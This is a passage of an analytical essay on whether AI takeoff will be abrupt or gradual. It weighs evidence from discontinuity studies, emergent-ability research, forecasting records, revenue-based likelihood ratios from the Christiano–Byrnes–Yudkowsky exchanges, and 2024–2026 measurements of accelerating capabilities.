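AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how the group measures a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is worth at least ten years and large if at least a hundred. A jump is robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departed from an established trend.

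AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, mostly ones that looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The two AI trends, chess program strength from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had no jumps of ten or more years' worth of progress. The image recognition trend ends in the year AlexNet, a neural network, won the main contest and drew many researchers to the method.

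Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for a jump in AI. Computing power for training was doubling every six months, so ten years of progress meant twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. A company that used sixteen times as much as the trend implied would have been only two years ahead. Large robust jumps are also rare. An average trend in the collection had about a 1 in 200 chance of one in any five years, so nearly everyone should have expected none in a given measure of AI, whatever they thought about takeoff.

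The method also does not count jumps that only return a measure to its trend. If a measure stalls for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day, AI Impacts records no jump. It would record none even if all progress came in such steps, which is close to what people who believe in rare insights expect.

Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 relative to straight lines and exponentials, but it never jumped more than ten years ahead of a hyperbola, which steepens without limit as it nears a certain date.

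On the Penn Treebank, an old test of next-word prediction, GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend in 2020. Someone could reasonably call that a small jump or no jump. But people who were startled by GPT-3 mostly cared about the range of tasks it could do, not this score.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is lower when it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Loss falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by about the same percentage. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that this pattern had held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

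Wei and colleagues also collected dozens of abilities that did not improve so steadily. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models could do almost no simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), when their scores rose sharply. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

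Experts could misinterpret a lack of improvement as models grew. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

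These graphs show performance against scale, not time. MMLU scores rose from chance to well above it as training compute grew 30- to 50-fold. If compute doubles every six months, that growth takes two and a half to three years. But OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, in about fifteen months. So how sudden an ability looks to outsiders depends partly on how much a developer scales up between models.

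### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created most of these jumps by the way they scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets a point only if all five digits are right. If the model has probability p of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, its chance of scoring is p⁵. They assume that p depends on the loss per digit as follows:

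p = e^(−loss)

In the table below, the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. (The rate is invented.)

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Chance of getting one digit right | Average digits right out of five | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
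| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

On a test of fifty sums, the two smallest models would probably get no more than one right. A graph of the scores would look flat and then jump, although the average number of correct digits rose steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by scoring the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. The ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers appeared suddenly when they required every digit to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. The researchers also deliberately made small image networks appear to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct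 pictures, by choosing a sharp enough scoring rule.

A jump under a strict scoring rule can still matter. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so an AI that improves smoothly digit by digit may become useful suddenly. The strict score is then a better guide to economic impact, though the number of correct digits still better predicts how the next model will perform.

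Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. This measure can register small improvements, but it still took off only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a strict scoring rule but rises steadily under a finer one. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

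### Abrupt learning inside models

Recent experiments have tracked single skills while a model is learning them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of five sizes, ten times each from different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low for much of its training, then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model, at most 1,000 training steps apart. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because a probability can rise by any amount.

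The leap came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied up to sixteen of these attention patterns from the model just after the leap into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability. Larger models usually learned the task sooner. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did.

Chance differences between training runs can make a trend look jumpy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size either succeed or fail depending on their random starting values. The odds of success rise gradually with size. A laboratory that trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump, even though the average of many runs would rise steadily.

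So neural networks do learn some things abruptly. But GPT-3 is over 400 times larger than the largest model Baherwani and colleagues studied, and the leaps happened during training, when outsiders normally see only finished models. The leaps are therefore only indirect evidence of whether the public record from 2019 to 2024 contained jumps.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Abrupt learning doesn't always show up in the loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) found that a tiny model went from producing fragments to coherent words at a distinct point in training, with no visible break in its loss curve.

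Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how this could happen on a large scale. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently needed ones first. They also assume that the frequency with which text calls for the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once the model has learned n skills, the loss it could still eliminate comes from all the rarer skills it lacks. Adding up their frequencies gives:

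remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

This is a power law. If α is 1, a model with 100 skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/100. Learning one more skill takes it to 1/101, a fall of only about 1 percent, even though a test of that skill alone would show the model going from failure to success.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly and at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

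The results were less clear for real language models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. That fits the theory if predicting most tokens takes many skills, but the same pattern would also appear if skills improved gradually.

Smooth loss is still some evidence against one very large jump, because an insight that suddenly improved predictions across most kinds of text would have caused a sudden drop in loss. But loss weights a skill by how often it helps predict ordinary text. A skill that matters for one token in a million would barely change the loss, even if it were the last skill an AI needed in order to do research by itself.

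### Results that surprised forecasters

People also call a result a jump when they had thought it very unlikely. Measuring this kind of jump requires probabilities that someone wrote down beforehand, but not a trend line.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviews forecasts he commissioned in 2021 for several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of math contest problems. The best system in 2021 solved about 7 percent of the MATH problems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the best system reached 67.5 percent. Both results were outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90 percent likely. They had expected about 52 percent on MATH in June 2025, so Minerva came close to that score nearly three years early.

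Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. By that date, the record on MATH was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the record on MMLU was 86.4 percent, at the 66th, so neither surprised him. Metaculus's forecasts were slightly better than his, while Hypermind's forecasters again far underestimated MMLU. Whether 2023 brought a jump in this sense therefore depends on whose forecast one uses.

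Steinhardt also estimated the sources of the year's gain of about 18 points on MATH. He attributed roughly 11 points to GPT-4's greater size and its better-chosen or larger training data, and 8 to training on worked solutions. He then subtracted one point because the new system had seen less mathematical text. If he was right, the year's progress came from several improvements of ordinary size.

A result may also surprise forecasters because they lacked information. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters at first gave only a 5 percent chance to MATH scores above 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt thought they had failed to anticipate Minerva, while the AI experts may have done better because they heard about it in time. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters' final forecasts still gave the eventual results on MATH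 and MMLU probabilities of only 9.3 and 7.2 percent, compared with 21.4 and 25 percent from the experts.

Like the olympiad medal, these surprises show that progress was faster than most forecasters expected, but not that it was abrupt. Minerva's result is the best candidate for a jump in this group, but MATH was too new to have a trend against which to measure the jump's size.

### The description that can enter the test

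The same five and a half years can look smooth or jumpy:

| Measure | What happened | Jumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Fell along power laws | No |
| Single tasks, all-or-nothing scoring | Often rose from near zero to good as models grew | Many |
| Single tasks, finer scoring | Mostly rose steadily, with some thresholds | Some |
| Skills inside small models | Often appeared suddenly during training | Many |
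| MATH and MMLU in 2022 | Far above the commissioned forecasts | Yes, as surprises |
| MATH and MMLU in 2023 | Close to the better forecasts | Mostly no |

A measure belongs in the symmetry test only if believers in abrupt takeoff would have cited a jump in it as evidence, and if a jump is more likely on one view than on the other. Loss is a poor choice because both sides can expect many small abrupt changes to average out. All-or-nothing scores on single tasks are also a poor choice because strict scoring produces jumps on either view.

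Anna's 2021 prediction was about a system years ahead of the trend. The most useful version of it concerns broad abilities that many people were trying to improve. No known leap in those abilities matches that of the Go programs, which Christiano had estimated to be about ten years ahead of the trend. GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead, and Minerva was nearly three years ahead of a forecast on a single benchmark. Nobody has counted such jumps systematically, so the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

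Progress in this period was smooth enough to count against someone who expected frequent big leaps, but Anna has to apply the same standard to evidence for and against her view. If she would have cited a lead of two or three years as support, she can cite Minerva, but she must also count the results that stayed near their trends. If only a ten-year lead would have impressed her, she didn't get one, but she should also ask how likely such a lead was in the first place.

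She also has to choose the measure before she looks. AI Impacts excludes measures constructed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest grocery store. A less obvious choice can mislead just as badly. Suppose there are ten independent measures of AI, each with a 20 percent chance of a jump if takeoff will be abrupt and a 10 percent chance if it will be gradual. If Anna names one in advance, her belief in abrupt takeoff should rise from 50 percent to 67 percent if it jumps and fall to 47 percent if it doesn't.

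But if she searches all ten measures afterwards, her chance of finding at least one jump is 89 percent if takeoff will be abrupt and 65 percent if it will be gradual. A listener who learns only that she found one should raise their belief in abrupt takeoff to about 58 percent. Her gradualist friend can search the same ten for a smooth curve, which he is almost certain to find either way, so his example should leave the listener at 50 percent. If they instead counted the jumps across all ten measures and found exactly one, the listener's belief should fall to 41 percent.

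## The reply that abrupt takeoff predicts nothing about early systems

Anna can grant that AI progressed smoothly from 2019 to mid-2024, on whatever measure she would have picked, and still deny that this is evidence against her view. She says abrupt takeoff is a claim about what happens once AI can improve itself, and no AI could do that in 2022.

Many people have given this reply in online forums. One complained that he was saying for about the thousandth time that nobody had expected sudden progress until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. Others argued that such self-improvement wasn't possible yet, so there was little evidence about how fast it would go. They added that takeoff hadn't started by Christiano's criterion, because neither of its doublings had begun.

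The man who was tired of repeating himself also admitted that the smoothness so far had been "mildly surprising to me". If his view had implied nothing about those years, he should have been only as surprised as a gradualist was. Suppose he gave a smooth stretch a 60 percent chance and a gradualist gave it 85 percent. Someone who began 70 percent confident in abrupt takeoff should then make a small update after seeing the smooth stretch, to about 62 percent.

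### Conservation of energy and the half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stated the defence most clearly, with an analogy, in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A physicist who believes in the law can still predict the half-life using other things she knows about nuclear physics. If her prediction is wrong, that is no reason to doubt conservation of energy.

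Byrnes said his belief in fast takeoff didn't affect his forecast of how much money existing AI systems would earn, any more than his belief in plate tectonics did. To forecast their earnings, he would look at what the systems could do and how big their markets were.

Conservation of energy passes the symmetry test. If tritium had turned out to have a half-life of twelve minutes instead of twelve years, nobody would have counted this as evidence for the law. So a hypothesis can legitimately predict nothing about a whole class of observations.

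Whether abrupt takeoff predicts anything about early systems depends on what one means by it. Byrnes meant that less than two years would pass between when people widely know how to build AGI and when it leaves humanity far behind. His claim could be true whether AI companies earn a billion dollars a year or a trillion before that period begins.

But most people who argue about takeoff also want to know how much warning the world will get. Christiano answered that if systems short of AGI transform the world first, the result is a slow takeoff, whatever AGI does when it arrives. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff in this sense is therefore predicting that earlier systems will have a limited impact, and a large impact from those systems would be evidence against that prediction.

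### Silence and vagueness

When people say that abrupt takeoff "predicts nothing" about early systems, they may mean that a believer in it should give each outcome the same probability as a gradualist would. In that case, no outcome is evidence for either view over the other. Or they may mean that the hypothesis is vague, so a believer should spread her probability over many outcomes. Abrupt takeoff then becomes less probable whenever a rival hypothesis makes a more definite prediction that turns out to be right.

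This difference came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, in September 2021. Christiano expected its value to start below $10 million a year and then double every year. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that anything could happen, and thought someone with that view should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. A few minutes later, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years.

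Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives steady growth a 60 percent chance and stagnation and a leap 20 percent each, while Yudkowsky gives each of the three a third. Someone who at first trusts the two men equally should put 36 percent of her weight on Yudkowsky after steady growth, and about 63 percent after stagnation or a leap. Although Yudkowsky hasn't predicted anything in particular, he loses credit if growth is steady and would have gained it from a leap.

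If his view instead predicted nothing about early systems, he would also say 60 percent for steady growth, and the two men would have nothing to bet on. So it is easy to tell which kind of view someone holds by comparing their forecasts of ordinary events with a gradualist's.

A researcher who commented on Byrnes's later writing treated abrupt takeoff as a vague view that implied almost nothing about investment in early AI, while the gradual view implied massive investment. When that investment came, he counted it as about two-to-one evidence for gradual takeoff. He noted that this makes little difference to someone who started out very confident in abrupt takeoff. Her confidence would fall from 95 percent to about 90.

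### The revenue calculation

Christiano had begun the 2023 exchange with a similar argument about revenue. He thought both sides expected AI to have a large effect on total world output only shortly before growth became explosive. So he looked for a measure on which their predictions would differ earlier, and chose the yearly revenue of "general and giant deep learning systems".

He said that on the gradual view, this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the abrupt view, it should stop somewhere lower, but its proponents hadn't said where. He suggested a range from $10 million, which he associated with "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just below the gradual view's figure. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase was equally likely to contain the stopping point.

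There are six tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 trillion. By the time revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed through two of them, and a third of the possible stopping points have gone. The abrupt view gave revenue a two-thirds chance of getting this far, while the gradual view made it practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/2 in favor of gradual takeoff. For any revenue R in the range, in dollars per year, it is:

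likelihood ratio for gradual takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

| Yearly revenue reached | Likelihood ratio for gradual takeoff | Belief in abrupt takeoff, from 50% | Belief in abrupt takeoff, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 40% | 61% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 33% | 54% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 25% | 44% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 14% | 28% |

Each row replaces the one above it. Someone who updated when revenue reached $1 billion can't multiply by the full factor of 3 when it reaches $100 billion, because her estimate already includes half of that evidence.

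Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. He thought the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year even if it never improved. The exact figure isn't very important because the scale is logarithmic. Revenue of $50 billion gives a factor of 2.6, and $200 billion gives 3.5.

Christiano complained that believers in fast takeoff were "not owning the predictions of their view". Byrnes objected that they had never made these predictions. He said Christiano was putting words in his mouth by treating the absence of a forecast as a prediction spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

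Byrnes was right that nobody can derive this spread from the idea of abrupt takeoff. But Christiano's reply was also reasonable. To find out what was true, he needed some probabilities for the abrupt view, even if its supporters hadn't supplied any. If Byrnes thought the even spread was wrong, he could propose another.

### Was a billion dollars always obvious?

Byrnes also argued that the gradual view deserved no credit yet, because the only one of its predictions that had come true was obvious to everybody. That prediction was that AI short of AGI would at some point earn more than $1 billion a year. He thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict otherwise, since the translation industry earns about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using a crude translation website in the 1990s. The view's controversial prediction, that AI would grow into an industry of more than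 $100 trillion, had not yet come true. He admitted that he was guessing what people would have found obvious and hadn't checked.

If he is right, the range should start at $1 billion. This removes the factor of 3/2, but the rest of the calculation holds, and revenue of $100 billion still favors gradual takeoff by two to one.

Christiano didn't think it had been obvious. Before language models worked, he could not have been sure that a system trained to imitate human text would be able to deal with customers, write marketing copy or help programmers. He expected a limit somewhere but didn't know where, so with each year that these systems became more useful, he grew more skeptical that a fundamental divide existed.

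The top of the range is just as uncertain. Christiano offered to raise it to $100 trillion, since he didn't think the gradual view was technically correct until AI earned that much. Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might have about as much impact as the internet or the car before leveling off. Christiano asked how likely Byrnes thought each possible ceiling was, and what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

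| Where early AI might stop on the abrupt view | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who holds the view in the last row can ignore AI revenue until it reaches $1 trillion a year, but must then make the whole update during the next tenfold increase. Christiano allowed for this possibility. Such a person could legitimately have kept their view unchanged in 2023, provided they really expected AI to earn that much before takeoff.

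People also disagree about which systems to count. Byrnes thought language models were not early versions of AGI, and that AGI would need a different design. If he counted only early versions of AGI, revenue would still be zero. Revenue from all software would have passed $1 trillion long ago, but that would not be evidence about takeoff. Christiano wanted to count systems that become much more useful when developers make them bigger. He thought language models clearly fit, though he called the boundary debatable.

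AGI's design matters less for warning than Byrnes suggested, because a world already transformed by language models would have had plenty of warning even if AGI later came from something else. But Byrnes replied that an impact the size of the internet's might not give much useful warning, because he thought safety researchers would be doing mostly the same things in a world without the internet. If he is right, even very large revenue might not bring the benefits that people hope for from a gradual takeoff.

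Byrnes did accept that anyone who hadn't expected language models to do what they do, or to improve so quickly, had to change their mind, and he included himself. But once he had updated on their abilities, he didn't think he learned much more from their revenue, which was small next to what companies spend on ordinary software. This is a good reason not to count abilities and revenue as two independent pieces of evidence.

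### A hypothesis that can only lose ground

The revenue calculation seems unfair in one respect, because the abrupt view keeps losing credibility as revenue rises and no amount of revenue could restore it. Christiano raised this objection himself and answered it with an example of two people who disagree about when the world will end.

Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any time between 0 and 1. As the world continues, Alice's view becomes more likely and Bob's less likely. A listener who trusts them equally at the start should give Bob's view a one-in-three chance if the world still exists at time 1/2.

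This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because the listener also knew that the world might end before then. She gave that a 25 percent chance, and it would have proved Bob right. Her possible later beliefs average out to where she started:

0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 100% = 50%

For abrupt takeoff, a takeoff from a small base corresponds to the world ending early. If an unknown laboratory's AI had taken over the world in 2021, when language models earned very little, that would have been overwhelming evidence for the abrupt view. Each year in which revenue rises and no such takeoff occurs is evidence against it.

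This argument doesn't depend on jumps, so it also applies to Clara, who never treated a jump as evidence. She may be consistent in ignoring smooth benchmark scores, but if she expected takeoff to come before AI had much impact, she should become less confident as the impact grows.

Christiano thought the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems was to expect AGI very soon. Other AI might then not have time to become important. Someone who believes this doesn't need to claim that early systems could earn only a little, but her view still becomes less plausible as years pass without AGI.

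### Output that stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky said more about early systems than the defence implies. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, he wrote that he expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He thought it massively overdetermined that output would not double over four years before then.

His main reason was regulation. A laboratory could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it. Better AI would not help much until it was powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy. He also argued that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology might have far less than 10 percent of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining chain reaction, he said, there was a reactor that could almost sustain one, but it didn't produce much power.

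As a test, Christiano proposed 10 percent growth in world output in a single year, which he thought very likely to happen before the end. Yudkowsky said this was consistent with his own model, but he would happily say it sounded much more like Christiano's view coming true, as long as AI was clearly the cause and the growth wasn't just a recovery from the pandemic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gave such a year an 80 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave it 10 percent. The evidence would favor Christiano by eight to one if the year came, and Yudkowsky by 4.5 to one if takeoff came first. But the evidence for Christiano would arrive as soon as the year was over, while the evidence for Yudkowsky would arrive only when the world was ending. They both noticed this problem and didn't settle on terms.

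Normal growth before takeoff can't decide between the two views either, since Christiano also expects it until AI is very powerful. Investment in AI and revenue from it should distinguish them sooner. Christiano pictured trillions of dollars going into AI, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could imagine exceptions, such as romantic chatbots that talked huge numbers of people out of their money, but he didn't think them likely.

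Yudkowsky did allow for much less than that. Asked what AI might look like after ten years without AGI, he mentioned self-driving cars, a much better Codex and romantic chatbots as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He would have found such a world mildly surprising at most. So it would be unfair to hold revenue of $100 billion against him as if he had spread his probability evenly from $10 million upwards. Most of the damage to his view should come if revenue rises from $100 billion to a few trillion dollars, and by his own account that damage should be severe.

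Yudkowsky also had expectations about how quickly AI would pass through the human range. In a 2008 essay, he drew a scale that put a village idiot and Einstein very close together. Some readers took this to mean that AI would go from one to the other in hours or days. Others said the scale was meant to show only how much room there was above Einstein, so later progress could not refute it. Yudkowsky joined that discussion and agreed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from apparent village-idiot level to apparent Einstein level.

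### What silence costs

Someone can still drop these predictions and keep the rest of the theory. She might say that self-improvement will be explosive when it comes, and that she has no idea what AI will earn or how its scores will rise until then. If she gives smooth progress the same probability as a gradualist does, then seeing smooth progress is no reason for her to change her mind.

If abrupt takeoff predicts nothing about early systems, then an early jump can't have been evidence for it. Someone who gives this reply must therefore stop counting early jumps as support for her view, including the rapid improvement of the Go programs that Yudkowsky cited in 2017.

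Yudkowsky was still using such evidence in 2021. He wrote that the people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. When asked for historical examples of sudden progress, he listed AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 alongside nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' airplane.

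Christiano replied that he was fine with a disagreement that had no observable consequences yet, but that Yudkowsky should then not claim credit for great predictions or say that the other side had made bad ones. In the comments, he added that he thought it plausible that they both expected the same near future. If so, he said, Yudkowsky could not say five years later that the world had turned out as he had said it would.

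If an early jump makes Hanson's view less likely, the absence of one must make it more likely, and the competing views together less likely by the same amount. So even if the early jumps only counted against Hanson, gradual progress would still count against the competing views. AlphaGo and language models also both came before the threshold, so someone who treats AlphaGo as an example of how technologies cross thresholds can't exclude language models for coming too early.

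Someone who holds that abrupt takeoff predicts nothing about early systems can still believe in it on evidence that never depended on AI's early progress, such as the comparison of humans with chimpanzees and the argument from feedback. These were the main reasons for believing in abrupt takeoff in 2008. But she can't say that the history of AI since then has strengthened the view.

### Jumps that would reveal the mechanism

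Under some versions of abrupt takeoff, a believer can treat certain early jumps as strong evidence and still learn very little from their absence. Byrnes's views provide the basis for one such version. He thought AGI was about figuring out things one doesn't know how to do, and that language models mostly recombined concepts people already had. In his view, they could sometimes invent a new concept or repair an inconsistency, but not reliably enough to build on their own results indefinitely. He expected some future system to be able to do that, and to improve very quickly once it could.

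Suppose Anna holds this view. If a small program had begun to invent useful concepts, learn them permanently and build on them for a week before it got stuck, she would have been right to get excited, because she would have seen a weak form of the process that is supposed to make takeoff abrupt. A sudden rise in a Go rating would have mattered less. She can treat only the first as evidence, as long as she decides beforehand what counts.

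She must still become slightly less confident in abrupt takeoff when no such program appears. Suppose the program had a 5 percent chance of appearing between 2019 and 2024 if takeoff will be abrupt, and a 0.5 percent chance if it will be gradual. If she started at 50 percent on abrupt takeoff, seeing the program would have raised her to 91 percent, while not seeing it lowers her to 49 percent.

This is the best form of the defence, but only people who would have ignored other jumps can use it. It is also weaker if they expected early signs of the process. If Anna had thought there was an even chance of seeing a weak version by 2024, and the gradualist had said 5 percent, its absence would lower her credence in abrupt takeoff from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

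In a different version of the reply, early progress is expected to be smooth. Some forecasters who build models around computing power expect steady progress until AI automates research, followed by a sharp acceleration. Smooth progress fits their models, and an early jump that didn't come from extra computing power would have counted against them.

All these versions need a threshold that people can recognize when AI reaches it. Otherwise, someone who believes in abrupt takeoff can keep saying the relevant stage hasn't started. Automated research is the usual candidate, but AI can take it over gradually. In the forum discussion, one participant doubted that anything magical would happen between automating 99.99 percent of his work and automating 100 percent, and guessed that AI was already closer to doing 20 percent of it than 1 percent.

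If AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, automating 20 percent of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast. Automating 50 percent makes it twice as fast, 90 percent ten times and 99 percent a hundred times. Outsiders could therefore see research accelerate well before AI does all of it, unless the last stages of automation happen very quickly. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they will.

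Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a chance of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. No AI could do this when he wrote in May 2026, so people who expect abrupt takeoff once such a system exists could still say that their main prediction was untested. After that, they won't be able to say so. If progress then continues at a pace that outsiders could have extrapolated, they will have to count that against their view, and they could write down now how long they would wait before doing so.

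## The same test applied to those who expected gradual takeoff

People who expect a gradual takeoff counted the smooth years up to mid-2024 as support for their view, so a later jump has to count against it unless the view predicted the jump. Suppose Ben is a gradualist who became more confident during those years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, a kind of model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Over the next two years AI improved faster than before. Ben says this doesn't count against his view, because gradualists always expected progress to speed up as AI got better. If that is true, he should be able to point to where they said it. If he can't, he is counting both steady and faster progress as support.

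### What gradualists had ruled out

Gradualists had predicted faster progress. Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff requires annual growth in world output to rise from about 3 percent to about 19 percent before it reaches 100 percent. Drexler expected AI services to speed up AI research long before any single system could improve itself. They wrote this in 2018 and 2019, so Ben isn't inventing the prediction after the fact.

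But Christiano had also said big leaps were unlikely where many people compete over something valuable, and by 2024 language models were among the most crowded fields.

A one-off jump and a lasting increase in the pace of progress can be easy to confuse on a graph. Suppose an index of AI ability rises by 7 points a year. A one-off gain of 14 points puts it two years ahead of its trend, and it stays two years ahead if the old pace resumes. If the pace doubles instead, the index is one year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two. If AI takes over more and more of the research, the pace may keep rising. Only the one-off gain is the kind of jump Anna said she expected.

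### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for such changes on four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Another is the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and one based on WeirdML, a programming test.

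The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. Checking predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

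Three of the four measures had sped up. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to earlier models and another to reasoning models. In that fit, reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast, which means there was both a jump and a steeper trend. But on any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Ben can doubt that there was a jump, though he can't rule it out.

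The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that kind of task. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. Progress in other areas may have sped up less.

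*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that allow a rough estimate of the jump's size. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a capability score of 127, and the reasoning model o3, from April 2025, has 149. Epoch AI estimated that scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly double the earlier rate. At the earlier rate of about 7 points a year, the score would have reached about 133 by April 2025, so o3 was a little over two years ahead of the old trend.

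Ben has to judge o3 by the standard he used for earlier models. GPT-3 and Minerva were one to three years ahead of a trend or a forecast. If he called the earlier period smooth despite them, he can also call progress smooth despite o3. If he thinks o3 was a jump, the earlier period probably contained jumps too, and he took too much credit for its smoothness.

When Christiano made his olympiad bet, he said an early gold would make a hard takeoff more likely, because it would suggest that progress is limited more by engineering effort than by slow growth in the size of AI systems. Reasoning models are a good example of progress that came more from engineering than from size. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, meaning they predicted text about equally well before further training. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers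 and developers reward the good ones. By Christiano's reasoning, this should count somewhat against a gradual takeoff. But the systems that won gold in 2025 were reasoning models, so he shouldn't count the medal and the new method as separate evidence.

### How much one jump can undo

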